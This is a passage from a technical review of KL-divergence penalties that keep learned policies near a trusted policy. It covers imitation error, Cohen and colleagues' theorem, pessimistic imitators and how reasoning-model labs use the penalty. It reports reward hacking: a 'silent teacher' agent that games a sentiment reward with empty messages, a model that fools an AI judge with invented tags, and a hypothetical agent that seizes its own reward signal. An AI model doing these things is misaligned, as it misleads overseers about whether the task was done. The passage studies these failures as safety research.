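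Laidlaw and colleagues expect the two penalties to differ for agents that hold long conversations or use tools. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) describes how the next state in a dialogue includes the user's response, so the model's words affect which states it meets later. But if the state is the complete transcript, the user's and the tools' responses cancel out, as the workings of the world do when whole journeys are compared, and the KL divergence between the occupancy measures again equals the discounted sum over the model's actions. An occupancy penalty differs from an action penalty when many transcripts can lead to the same state, such as the files on a server or the balance of an account, just as many sequences of doses can lead to the same glucose level.

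There is little evidence yet about how such penalties work for language-model agents. The closest work seems to be *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024), which replaces a constraint on actions with one on state–action occupancy to reduce compounding errors. A constraint on actions gives an agent little guidance once it reaches a situation missing from the expert's examples, while the occupancy constraint favours actions that lead back to familiar states.

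Some recent work on tool-using agents has dropped the penalty. *Tree-Aware Posterior Distillation for Long-Horizon Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states the standard objective with a KL penalty but sets its weight to zero, following several other recent papers.

*Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (Çağatan and Zhao, 2026) converts a set of grid worlds, including the tomato task, into text. These grid worlds are a natural place to test an occupancy penalty. Without any training on the task, GPT-5-mini earned an apparent reward of 13.26 for watering tomatoes but a true reward of 3.41. In other grid worlds, reinforcement learning on smaller models widened the gap between apparent and true reward. Finer credit assignment, different prompts and a bonus for more random behaviour did not solve the problem.

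A model that exploits the reward before reinforcement learning would be a poor nominal policy for such a test, because the penalty would help preserve the exploit. The designers would need examples from a person or program that does the task properly.

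## When the trusted policy is known only through an imitation

An engineer can work out what the 30-metre rule would do in any state. Nobody can do that for a person, and in many applications the trusted policy is a person or a record of what many people did. Developers who want to penalise departures from such a policy have to compute the penalty against a model of it. *Treatment, evidence, imitation, and chat* (2025) describes fitting such a model to a hospital's records. The model recommends a statin for high cholesterol because clinicians there usually do. The penalties in earlier sections that involved human drivers, Diplomacy players and writers were also computed against models of those people. A policy can stay close to a model like this while departing completely from the people it imitates.

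### Close to the model, far from the person

Let τ be the person's policy, π0 the imitation policy and π the learned one. Imitation training makes KL(τ ‖ π0) small by raising the probability that π0 gives to the person's recorded actions. The penalty keeps KL(π ‖ π0) small. The designers want KL(π ‖ τ) to be small, but the other two do not limit it.

Suppose a driver's policy τ never overtakes on the hard shoulder, but the imitation policy π0 does so 0.5% of the time. Then KL(τ ‖ π0) is ln(1/0.995) = 0.005 nats, so the imitation is almost perfect by the training measure. If a learned policy π copies the imitation, KL(π ‖ π0) is 0 but KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite. Even if π uses the hard shoulder 20% of the time, KL(π ‖ π0) is only 0.56 nats. Cohen and colleagues use an example of this kind to prove that KL(τ ‖ π0) and KL(π ‖ π0) can both be arbitrarily small while KL(π ‖ τ) is infinite.

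Recordings rarely rule out such an error. The imitation policy would avoid the hard shoulder for a hundred decisions in a row 61% of the time, so a hundred recorded decisions in which the driver avoided it are only weak evidence against the imitation. The recordings also cover only the situations that the driver encountered. *A Recipe for Physical Action Model Training* (2026) defines imitation error as an average over the expert's histories, and notes that a controller in use meets situations that depend on its own actions. A low imitation error is therefore only weak evidence that the imitation is accurate in situations that only the learned policy reaches.

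How much more data helps depends on the task. *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023) proves that in some simple classes of task, the divergence between expert and imitation over whole trajectories shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of independent demonstrations. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* (2025) considers a setting with infinitely many possible questions and several acceptable answers to each, where no number of examples is enough to match a particular demonstrator's choices under KL divergence in either direction. A model can still give good answers in that setting without matching any demonstrator, but the mismatch matters for a deviation penalty, because its purpose is to keep the learned policy near a particular demonstrator.

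### What a careful predictor must allow for

Cohen and colleagues prove that an optimiser can exploit even the best imitator in theory, a Bayesian one, whenever something happens for the first time. A Bayesian imitator keeps many hypotheses about the person, gives more weight to those that predicted the person's actions well, and predicts with the weighted average.

Suppose the imitator has two hypotheses about a driver. Under the "steady" hypothesis, which has 99.9% of the weight, the driver tailgates in 1% of decisions whatever the weather. Under the "snow" hypothesis, which has the other 0.1%, the driver behaves the same way until it first snows and then always tailgates. The two hypotheses make identical predictions until it snows, so ten years of dry-weather recordings leave their weights unchanged.

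Now it snows, and the learned policy starts to tailgate at every decision. The imitator predicts each action from everything so far, including the learned policy's actions, so each act of tailgating counts as evidence for the snow hypothesis.

| Decision since the first snow | Imitator's probability of tailgating | KL cost (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1% | 4.51 |
| 2 | 10% | 2.30 |
| 3 | 91% | 0.09 |
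| 4 | 99.9% | 0.001 |
| First 100 together | | 6.91 |

If the imitator had only the steady hypothesis, the penalty would be 4.61 nats per decision, or 461 nats over a hundred decisions. The snow hypothesis caps the total at ln(1/0.001) = 6.91 nats, however long the tailgating goes on. This cap holds even though the hypothesis is false and the real driver would have slowed down.

The theorem replaces these two hypotheses with all the hypotheses that a computer could run. It uses *Solomonoff induction*, an idealised form of Bayesian prediction that gives a program of n bits a prior weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so that simpler accounts of the person start with more weight. Let K(x) be the length in bits of the shortest program that computes or recognises x. Let E be an event that has just happened for the first time, U the objective that the agent maximises, and v any value below the best that the agent could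 expect to achieve. Then there is a policy whose expected value is above v and for which

KL(π ‖ π0) < Δ·ln 2 nats, where Δ = K(U) + K(E) + K(v·p) + d

Here p is the probability that the predictor gave to the history so far, and d is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy. (The paper states the looser limit Δ/ln 2, but its proof gives Δ·ln 2.)

The proof takes any program that might describe the person and adds an instruction to search for a policy worth more than v and follow it once E has happened. This adds at most Δ bits, so the modified program has at least 2^(−Δ) times the weight of the original. The two programs make the same predictions until E happens, so data from before E can't change the ratio of their weights. When E happens, the modified programs together hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight, and they all predict the high-value policy. The imitator therefore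 gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the high-value policy gives it, which limits the log-ratio to Δ·ln 2.

If the addition took 20 bits, the modified programs would hold about a millionth of the weight, and the policy's KL divergence from the imitator would total at most 14 nats over its whole future. With a fixed penalty weight of 0.1, the total penalty is at most 1.4 points, while the agent can keep collecting the extra reward at every step. Copying the imitator adds no KL divergence, so the agent can also do that until a suitable event occurs and still have its entire KL budget left.

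More training data hardly helps. As the data grows, the simplest event that has not yet happened takes longer to describe, but only extremely slowly. For example, after a million recorded steps, "step one billion" has not happened yet, and it takes only a few characters to write down. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

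### What is idealised

Solomonoff induction is impossible to compute, and no language model or driving model performs it. The theorem also shows that a high-value policy with a small penalty exists, but not that training would find it. Whether the policy is harmful depends on the objective. Cohen and colleagues consider an agent that could get the most reward by taking control of its own reward signal, and they assume it is clever enough to realise this.

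The size of Δ matters too. Cohen and colleagues call the constant d small, since it covers a search procedure, Bayes' rule and a few conditional statements, but they give no figure. If the whole addition took 500 bits, the limit would be 347 nats. The theorem would then give no reason to reject a budget of 10 or 20 nats, though it would still mean that a budget of several hundred was unsafe regardless of the training data.

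Even so, the mechanism does not depend on the details of Solomonoff induction. Any predictor that remains uncertain about what a person will do in new situations must give some probability to conduct the person would never show, and simple conduct gets the most. A predictor that ruled out such conduct would often be wrong, because people sometimes change their behaviour when circumstances change.

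### The silent teacher

To test whether real models behave this way, Cohen and colleagues set up a conversation between a teacher and a student. Mixtral 8x7B, a language model trained only to predict text, wrote the student's lines. The agent wrote the teacher's lines, and Mixtral also served as the agent's nominal policy. A small sentiment classifier scored how positive each student reply was, from 0 to 1, and the agent received that score as its reward. Each conversation ended at 256 tokens.

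Positive replies from a student are plausibly a sign of good teaching when the teacher talks like an ordinary person, but nobody wants to maximise them. The team gave the agent a KL budget for the whole conversation and raised it from zero to either 10 or 20 nats during the first half of training. They trained three agents with a budget of 20 nats and four with 10, and discarded one of the four because it earned much less reward than the others.

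With a budget of 20 nats, the agent learned to send empty messages. When the teacher's message is empty, the student's reply is usually empty too, and the classifier scores it as neutral, which earns 0.5. Empty messages also leave room for many replies in 256 tokens. The agent used much of its budget on the first few empty messages. After that, Mixtral itself predicted more of them, so each further one used very little. The agent then used another part of its budget on a single switch from double to single line spacing, which made room for still more replies. With 10 nats, the agent did not have enough budget to change the spacing and could not always keep the conversation empty, but it used nearly all its budget trying.

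GPT-3.5-turbo, another language model, then compared pairs of transcripts.

| Comparison | Preferred as better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Mixtral v. 10-nat agent | Mixtral, 84.7% | Mixtral, 71.0% |
| Mixtral v. 20-nat agent | Mixtral, 88.7% | Mixtral, 96.0% |
| 10-nat agent v. 20-nat agent | 10-nat agent, 82.3% | 10-nat agent, 85.7% |

The margins of error, between 2 and 5 percentage points, account for the number of comparisons but not for the small number of agents or the reliance on a single automated judge. Leaving out the least optimised agent probably also made the 10-nat results look worse. But the transcripts leave little doubt about what the agents learned.

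A policy can stay within 10 nats of the nominal policy while always doing something the nominal policy does only once in 22,000 times. Cohen and colleagues find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the teachers in Mixtral's training data would keep answering a remark like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. If they are right, the agent was within 10 nats of Mixtral but more than 10 nats from the people whose text Mixtral learned from. Nobody can measure the distance from those people, so this is an estimate.

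The experiment does not test one step of the theory. The theorem relies on high-reward policies being simple to describe because a short program can search for them. Silence is simple for a different reason, and it happens to earn high reward in this task. The results support the other steps, since the model gave some probability to simple behaviour that its sources would hardly ever show, and the agent found that behaviour and amplified it.

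### Total divergence and divergence per token

Developers of language models often set and report the penalty per token. A fixed total budget allows less divergence per token in a longer conversation, so one might expect the agent to behave more like the original model. Cohen and colleagues tested this by continuing training with conversations of 512 tokens instead of 256, while keeping the total budgets the same.

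In the longer conversations, the 10-nat agents sent empty messages about as often as before, and the 20-nat agents sent them more often. Averaged over the transcript, 20 nats is 0.08 nats per token in the short conversations and 0.04 in the long ones, so this usual measure halved even though the 20-nat agents departed further from normal conversation. An agent uses nats only once to make silence likely, so a longer conversation has more silence in it.

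A small per-token figure can also add up to a large total. An agent that averages 0.02 nats per token over 1,000 tokens has used 20 nats, which is enough to make it certain to do something the nominal policy would do with a probability of one in 485 million. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of the total. Their theorem concerns the total over the agent's whole lifetime, which a budget that resets with each conversation does not limit.

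Changing the distance measure does not solve the problem. A total-variation cap fails even with a perfect copy of the person, and a quantilizer that samples from an imitation limits harm only relative to the imitation's own rate of harm.

### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose changing the imitator. They use the *pessimistic* imitator from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which adapted the cautious agent of *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). This imitator gives each action the lowest probability it has under any serious hypothesis, rather than an average across hypotheses. These probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the imitator asks the person what to do.

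A hypothesis counts as serious if its weight is at least α times the total weight of that hypothesis and all those ranked above it. Suppose α is 0.05 and there are three hypotheses about a driver.

| | Weight | Hold | Close up | Tailgate | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful driver | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0 | |
| Hurried driver | 0.09 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | |
| Reckless driver | 0.01 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
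| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | | 0.864 | 0.117 | 0.019 | 0 |
| Pessimistic imitator | | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.30 |

The reckless hypothesis falls below the threshold, so the last row is the minimum over the other two. If the real driver is the careful one, who never tailgates, a learned policy that always tailgates is only 3.96 nats from the ordinary imitator but infinitely far from the pessimistic one.

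The guarantee follows in one line. As long as the true description of the person is among the serious hypotheses, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action more probability than the person does. Each log-ratio in the KL divergence is therefore at least as large as it would be with the person's own probabilities, so

KL(π ‖ pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π ‖ τ)

and any policy within a given budget of the imitator is also within that budget of the person. If the truth has prior weight w and α is below δ·w, it stays among the serious hypotheses forever with a probability of at least 1 − δ. For a prior weight of one in a million and 99% confidence, α must be below 10⁻⁸.

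This is as good as knowing the person's policy exactly, but no better. It firmly excludes anything the person would never do, but not a disaster the person causes once in a million times, because a KL budget of 2.3 nats still lets that disaster happen 20% of the time.

A smaller α also makes the imitator ask more often. At α = 0.005 the reckless hypothesis in the table becomes serious, so the lowest probability of every action is zero and the imitator always asks. Even at α = 0.05, any policy that always acts for itself is at least ln(1/0.7) = 0.36 nats from the imitator. The agent must therefore be allowed to decline to act, and Cohen and colleagues suggest giving it no reward when it declines, so that it acts whenever its budget allows. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (2026) warns that the option to decline can leave a model in training with neither a useful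 reward signal nor an effective KL penalty.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that the questions become rarer. If θ is the probability of asking at a given step, the expected sum of θ³ over all time is at most

|A| · (24/w + 12) / α³

where |A| is the number of actions. The limit is finite, so the imitator cannot go on asking at a steady rate, but it can be enormous. With two actions, w = 0.01 and α = 0.001, it is about 5 trillion.

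Their simulation did far better than that. A simulated travel agency employee chooses restaurants for three clients by setting four yes-or-no features, such as whether the restaurant has a Michelin star. Clients leave if the choices stop matching their tastes, and some leave after a single wrong choice. The imitator started with 531,441 hypotheses about the employee. Each run had 32,768 steps, and about three eighths of them called for a recommendation. The imitator asked the employee 487 times on average, or for roughly one recommendation in 25. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

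That success depended on conditions that real tasks rarely meet. The true description of the employee was one of the hypotheses, and the computer could keep track of all of them. No finite list of programs is likely to contain an exact description of a real person, and the theorem does not cover a list that contains only a good approximation. Designers would also have to guess the prior weight of the true description to set α. Cohen and colleagues accept that nobody knows how to approximate the method for a language model. The obvious approach is to train several models and take the lowest probability among them, but they are reluctant to endorse this where catastrophes are possible, unless there is a strong argument that the models cover all the likely descriptions of the person.

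### Towards a practical version

No full approximation seems to have appeared since, but recent work has made parts of the idea practical. Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025), in *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, combine several models when only some of them are safe and nobody knows which. The program draws an output from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with probability

(average of the s lowest probabilities that the models give it) / (average of all their probabilities)

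where s is the number of models assumed to be safe. If it accepts nothing in R attempts, it gives no answer.

Suppose there are three models and s is 2. If the models assign an output probabilities of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12, it is accepted with probability 0.09/0.10 = 90%. If one model assigns it 0.3 and the other two assign it 0.001 each, it is accepted with a probability of about 1%. Kalai and colleagues prove that, for any definition of "unsafe", the chance of an unsafe output is at most R times the average for the safest s models. With s = 1 and R = 1, their procedure outputs each item with the lowest probability that any model assigns it and otherwise abstains, which is the pessimistic imitator's rule applied to a fixed set of models.

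The procedure doesn't supply the right set of models. If every model gives some probability to tailgating in the snow, the lowest of those probabilities is still above zero. The procedure also abstains when the models seldom agree. With three models, two of them safe and overlapping by 20%, the chance of getting no answer after R attempts is at most 0.9 to the power R. That is 35% for ten attempts, but the guarantee then allows ten times the safe models' risk. The overlap between ordinary language models may be exponentially small for long texts, but it should be larger for a controller that chooses among a few actions. *Towards Provably Secure Generative AI* (2025) extends the method by recording acceptance probabilities after failed attempts and excluding models that appear unsafe for a given task.

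In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) prove that, without further assumptions, any agent either constantly asks its mentor for help or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's policy belongs to a class that is learnable in the ordinary sense, both the rate of asking and the amount by which the agent falls short of the mentor can approach zero.

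*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends this to agents that also pursue a reward and can never start again. Its agent needs no weights over hypotheses. It asks for help when the current state is too unlike any state in which it has seen the mentor act, assuming that similar states call for similar actions. However, its shortfall may shrink slowly. If n numbers describe a state, the bound on the total shortfall after T steps grows as T to the power (2n + 1)/(2n + 2). With ten numbers and a million steps, the bound on the average shortfall per step falls only by about half, ignoring constants. These agents also come without a proof that they never overstate the probability of an action, which is the property that makes the pessimistic imitator suitable for a KL penalty.

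### Imitations that are too confident

The ordinary Bayesian imitator fails because it leaves too many possibilities open in unfamiliar situations. Neural networks that control machines often leave too few open. In *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*, Rudner, Lu and colleagues examined networks that learn a mean action and a noise level for each state from an expert's demonstrations. In a simulated task in which a robot hand opens a door, the noise was largest near the demonstrations and fell almost to zero elsewhere, where it should be larger because the network is guessing. Training rewards the network only for fitting the recorded states, so nothing keeps the noise high in other states.

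For Gaussian policies, a difference between the mean actions adds its square divided by 2σ0² to the penalty, where σ0 is the imitation's noise level. This is why shrinking noise made training unstable in the test described earlier. The penalty's pull on an action a during training is proportional to (a − u0)/σ0², where u0 is the imitation's mean action. In such a state u0 is often poor as well, so the penalty pushes the learner towards a bad action that no expert chose.

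Rudner and colleagues tried several simple remedies. Setting a minimum noise level stops the penalty from becoming infinite, but it still pulls the learner towards the imitation's bad guesses. Rewarding the imitation for being noisy helped only partly and produced islands of high noise in odd places. Averaging several networks did not fully prevent the collapse. Replacing the Gaussian with a heavier-tailed distribution makes the pull grow as 1/σ0 instead of 1/σ0², but the learner still achieved nothing useful on two robot-hand tasks.

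The imitation that worked was a *Gaussian process*, which predicts from the similarity between the current state and the recorded ones. With one recorded state, no measurement noise and a similarity k between 0 and 1, the variance of its prediction is 1 − k². This is 0.19 in a familiar state with a similarity of 0.9, and 0.99 in an unfamiliar one with a similarity of 0.1. A departure of one unit from the imitation's mean therefore adds 2.6 nats to the penalty in the familiar state and 0.5 nats in the unfamiliar one.

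With this imitation policy, the learner opened the door in 90% of attempts after 100,000 interactions. AWAC, the best earlier method, needed about four times as many. To check that the variance was responsible, the team gave several imitation policies the same mean actions and changed only the variances. The mean actions alone succeeded about 80% of the time. Success rose to nearly 100% with the Gaussian process's variances, but never exceeded about 20% with variances from neural networks, including averaged ones. On a simulated running task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as fifteen.

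The Gaussian process takes longer to compute. A round of training on the running task took 16 seconds instead of 12 with 1,000 recorded steps, and 47 seconds instead of 12 with 15,000. The computation needed for each prediction grows with the square of the number of recorded steps, so the method suits a few expert demonstrations better than years of driving data.

The Gaussian process also protects against a different danger, that of holding the learner to a bad guess. Its variance rises in unfamiliar states, which weakens the penalty there and lets the learner explore and find something better. This is sensible when the reward is right and the designers want reliable learning. But if the reward may be wrong, its mistakes are most likely to go unnoticed in unfamiliar states, and the pessimistic imitator would tighten the restraint there and call for human help.

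## What the penalty costs and how its strength is chosen

A penalty that keeps a learner from exploiting errors in the reward also limits how well it can perform when the reward is correct. The size of this loss depends on the task, the nominal policy and the penalty weight. Since 2025, developers of language models have disagreed about whether the penalty's benefits justify the loss, and several have dropped it.

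### A ceiling on improvement

Consider a single decision in which the rewards under π0 are roughly normally distributed, with standard deviation σ. The tilted policy then gains σ·√(2·KL) over the nominal policy, as shown earlier. Since no other policy at the same divergence earns more than the tilted one, every policy satisfies

gain ≤ σ·√(2·KL)

A learner that diverges from the trusted policy by 2 nats can therefore improve on it by at most two standard deviations. An improvement of one standard deviation requires at least 0.5 nats, three require 4.5 and four require 8. Suppose the delivery plans that a trusted dispatcher might choose vary in cost with a standard deviation of £100 a day. A learner within 2 nats of the dispatcher then saves at most £200 a day on average, and saving £400 would require at least four times the divergence.

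The ceiling applies to the proxy reward that the learner trains on, so when that reward contains errors, the same departure from the trusted policy gains less true reward. In the earlier example, the true reward had a standard deviation of 1 and the error had a standard deviation of 3, so the proxy's standard deviation is √10, or 3.16. Two nats of divergence can then raise the proxy by up to 6.3 points, but the best penalised policy gains only 0.63 points of true reward.

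A reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one is far from normal and has a different limit. If π0 answers correctly with probability p, a policy that always gives one of π0's correct answers, in their original proportions, is only ln(1/p) nats away. The best penalised policy scores at least as well as this one, so its average reward falls short of the maximum by at most

λ · ln(1/p)

With p = 10%, the bound on the loss is 1.15 at a penalty weight of λ = 0.5, which guarantees nothing, and 0.002 at λ = 0.001. Weights of 0.001 and below are common in training on mathematics. The best penalised policy loses almost nothing at these weights, so any harm from the penalty must come from how training proceeds.

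Long control tasks can lose much more, as in the pandemic simulator, where the penalised policies fell far short of the best one.

### What the nominal policy lacks

The penalty rules out any action that π0 never takes, however good that action is. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes this point about language models' responses. The penalty also disadvantages actions that π0 rarely takes. At λ = 0.5, an action with a probability of one in 10,000 under π0 needs a reward about 4.6 points higher than a near-certain action's to become equally likely.

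An experiment with an image generator shows this drawback. *GARDO* (He, Ye and colleagues, 2025) trained the generator to draw the requested number of objects, using prompts for one to nine. The paper then tested it on prompts for ten, which the original model drew correctly only 1% of the time.

| Penalty weight | One to nine objects | Ten objects |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 28% | 1% |
| 0.04 | 41% | 9% |
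| 0.01 | 56% | 27% |
| 0 | 77% | 28% |

The heavier penalty lowered accuracy on both kinds of prompt. A penalty of 0.01 still lowered it a lot on the trained numbers but hardly at all on the new one. All the trained models had the same number of training steps, so a penalised model might catch up with more training.

Such slow progress is partly due to reduced exploration. A learner improves only by trying things, and a heavily penalised learner mostly tries what π0 would have tried. However, an unpenalised learner can also stop exploring by settling too early on one way of answering, so the penalty can increase or decrease exploration overall. *KairosVL* (2026), which trained a model to interpret time series, got its best results by using the penalty while the model learned to recognise patterns and removing it while the model learned to reason about them.

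If the nominal policy is poor, the learned policy also inherits its faults. If a bad habit lowers the reward by 0.1 points and λ = 0.5, the best penalised policy multiplies the odds of that habit by exp(−0.2), or 0.82, so most of it remains. CORE-RL's averaging leaves a similar bias.

*GEM-MPC* (2026) argues that when a robot learns from a planning program, copying poor plans into the reference policy π0 lowers the best penalised score the robot can achieve. That score is λ·ln Z, where Z is the average of exp(r/λ) under π0. For the car that chose between holding its gap and closing up, the score at λ = 0.5 is 0.25 when π0 closes up 10% of the time but only 0.03 when π0 does so 1% of the time. The method therefore copies an old plan only if its estimated value, on the exponential scale used in Z, is at least the current reference policy's average. The paper acknowledges that raising the best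 achievable score does not guarantee a better policy, because training may not reach it.

### When learning without a penalty would fail

The penalty does no net harm if the learner would have done worse without it. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* reports a comparison using two small language models, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, trained on school mathematics problems. In one version of the training, a program checked the final answer exactly. In the other, a small language model judged the final answer, with the correct one available to it. The table gives accuracy on test problems, measured by the exact check in both cases.

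| Reward during training | Model size | Before training | No penalty | KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact check | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 52.1% | 44.2% |
| Exact check | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 72.9% | 72.4% |
| AI judge | 0.5 billion | 3.0% | 20.7% | 24.2% |
| AI judge | 1.5 billion | 37.5% | 1.9% | 55.5% |

With the exact check, the penalty lowered the smaller model's score by 8 points and the larger one's by almost nothing. With the judge, training without the penalty made the larger model's accuracy collapse and produced answers with extra brackets and invented tags that fooled the judge. The researchers did not tune the penalty weight for this task, so a better weight might have reduced the drop in the first row.

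Training can also break down even when the reward has no known fault. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that removing the penalty easily led to collapse, and that a weight of 0.0001 was enough to prevent it. A weight that small hardly changes which policy is best, so the benefit must come from steadier training.

*Target Policy Optimization* (2026) found a similar collapse in tasks that gave a reward only at the end. But the penalty there was for distance from the recent policy that had generated the training data. The result supports limiting each update, as a trust region does, but is not evidence about staying near a trusted policy.

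The reward sometimes doesn't measure abilities that the developers want to keep. In *Tool-Adaptive LLM Reranker* (2026), a model trained only to score the relevance of search results lost much of its general language and factual ability. Adding a penalty for departing from the original model preserved that ability. A comparison of relevance scores alone would not have shown this benefit.

### Setting the strength

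The simplest method is to keep λ fixed throughout training, but the right value depends on the scale of the reward and can change during training. A new exploit can make the penalty negligible, as Cohen and colleagues discovered. The penalty can also come to outweigh the reward as the policy moves away from π0, and stop further learning. The formula λ = σ√(1 − r²) doesn't solve this, because designers rarely know the correlation r.

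Ziegler and colleagues had a different problem in 2019. Runs with the same weight but different random seeds ended at quite different distances from the original model, which made them hard to compare. For some experiments they therefore chose a target divergence and adjusted the weight after each update:

e = (measured KL − target KL) / target KL, limited to between −0.2 and 0.2

λ ← λ · (1 + 0.1·e)

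With a target of 10 nats and a measured divergence of 15, e is 0.5 before the limit and 0.2 after it, so the weight rises by 2%. At that rate the weight takes 35 updates to double and 116 to grow tenfold. The limit prevents wild swings in the weight, but it also slows the controller's response when the policy learns an exploit. And if the policy is closer to π0 than the target, the controller keeps lowering the weight, which encourages further departures even if they gain little.

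A *Lagrange multiplier* treats the limit as a constraint. The learner maximises the reward minus λ times the divergence, while a second rule adjusts λ:

λ ← max(0, λ + η·(measured KL − d))

Here d is the cap and η is a small step size. Unlike the previous rule, this one can reduce the penalty to zero when the policy stays within the cap. If the policy then finds an exploit, λ has to rise from zero while the policy is already over the cap.

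The multiplier may also never settle. In the earlier example, the three controllers have distances 0, 4 and 10 and rewards 0, 1 and 5. If the cap is 4, the learner picks the most distant controller when λ is below 0.5, which makes λ rise, and the nominal one when λ is above 0.5, which makes λ fall. It therefore switches between the two, using the distant controller about 40% of the time. Its average distance is 4, but it exceeds the cap whenever it uses the distant controller, and it never uses the one at distance 4, which meets the cap and earns a reward.

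A hard budget avoids such breaches by construction. If b is the remaining budget, then after each decision

b ← b − KL(π ‖ π0) in that state

and the network may choose only policies that b can pay for. Once b reaches zero, the learner must act exactly as π0 would. The guarantee holds at every moment of training, but the budget says nothing about how to spend it, as the silent teacher showed. It may also run out at a bad time. A car that uses its last nats to start overtaking would have to finish under a nominal policy that perhaps never overtakes, and so has no sensible rule for being in that lane.

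### Over-optimisation and early stopping

For language models, the early evidence about the penalty's strength came from Gao, Schulman and Hilton's *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They used a large reward model in place of human judgement to label training data for smaller proxy reward models, then trained language models on the proxies' scores. This let them track the "true" score, given by the large model, as optimisation continued.

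With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, the gain in true score under reinforcement learning roughly followed

d · (a − b·ln d)

where a and b depend on the proxy. With a = 1 and b = 0.4, for instance, the gain peaks at about 1.8 when the divergence is 20 nats, and falls back to zero at about 150. The proxy score can keep rising throughout. Using the square root makes sense in view of the normal-distribution ceiling, which is a straight line in d. The b term describes how far the true score falls below such a line.

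Gao and colleagues then varied the penalty weight. The true score still depended only on the distance from the original model. A penalised run stopped at an earlier point on the same curve, so the penalty had much the same effect on the true score as ending training sooner. They warned that the result might be sensitive to training settings. If the result holds, a developer who can measure the true score could save the model when that score peaks, so the penalty would mainly help those who can't.

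### Reasoning models without the penalty

In 2025 many teams began training models to write long chains of reasoning before answering, mostly with exact checks of the final answer. *DAPO* (2025), an influential recipe from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, left out the penalty on the grounds that a reasoning model's distribution can move far from the original during training, so the restriction "is not necessary". As stated, this argument is weak, because moving far from the original can make a model worse as well as better. A better reason for leaving out the penalty is that the recipe uses exact checks, which leave less to exploit than a learned reward model does.

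DAPO, which trains without the penalty, scored 50% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, with a model of 32 billion parameters. GRPO reached 30% with the same model. The DAPO team attributes all 20 points to five other changes, such as discarding questions that the model always or never gets right. Training without the penalty can therefore work well, but the result doesn't show that removing it helped.

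The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) tests the penalty directly. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a penalty weight of 0.001, then continued training from that point both with and without the penalty. With the penalty, the model moved rapidly back towards the reference and its AIME score stopped improving significantly. The team trained its released models without the penalty.

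This looks odd next to the bound of λ·ln(1/p), which implies that a weight of 0.001 takes almost nothing off the reward. Response length may explain it, because the divergence adds up over every token but a correct answer is rewarded only once. If a model's new style of reasoning differs from the original by 0.05 nats per token, a response of 10,000 tokens accumulates 500 nats, which takes half a point off the reward at a weight of 0.001. The ideal policy would need only a few nats to answer correctly, but training may reach correct answers by changing the style of the whole response. This would also fit an experiment by the Open-Reasoner-Zero team, described in the survey *100 Days After DeepSeek-R1* (2025), in which the penalty significantly limited the growth in response length.

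The survey lists several other recipes that did well without the penalty, including Dr. GRPO and Xiaomi's MiMo. It also lists two that kept the penalty and reported substantial gains, Light-R1 and *Logic-RL* (2025). These recipes differ in many other ways, so comparing their scores is weak evidence of the penalty's effect. *Self-Aligned Reward* (2025) removed the penalty while training a 1.7-billion-parameter model and found only a small difference in accuracy. Whether accuracy rose or fell depended on which reward the model was trained with.

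NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) argued against dropping the penalty. It used a weight of 0.0001 and found that the penalty stabilised training and kept the model's answers varied. It suggested that the case for removal applies mainly to models with no prior training on worked examples, whereas NVIDIA's model could already reason coherently. That cannot be the whole explanation, because Skywork started from a larger model of the same family, with the same kind of prior training, and reached the opposite conclusion. Skywork's weight was ten times as large, and NVIDIA also replaced the reference model periodically.

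### What laboratories report now

The formula that many teams used for the penalty may have caused some of the trouble. For each sampled token, they added

π0/π − ln(π0/π) − 1

to the quantity that training minimises. Its average is the correct KL divergence, but its gradient is not. Suppose the model samples a token to which it gives a probability of 0.0005 and the reference gives 0.5. Differentiating this formula pushes the token's probability back up with a weight of 999, while the correct gradient has a weight of ln 1,000, or 6.9. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its model of that name, blames such unbounded weights for noisy updates and unstable training, and corrects the formula. Skywork and NVIDIA both used the uncorrected version, so their results may partly reflect this error.

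DeepSeek kept the corrected penalty but varied its strength by subject. It found that a weak penalty, or none, could give better results in some subjects, such as mathematics. This is consistent with the comparison between the exact check and the AI judge, since mathematical answers are unusually easy to verify.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that DeepSeek still trained specialist models with GRPO, using settings close to those of its earlier work, but replaced the final stage of mixed reinforcement learning with *on-policy distillation*. In this method, a model learns to match the probabilities that teacher models give to its own outputs, so closeness to other policies is the goal of training rather than a restraint on it.

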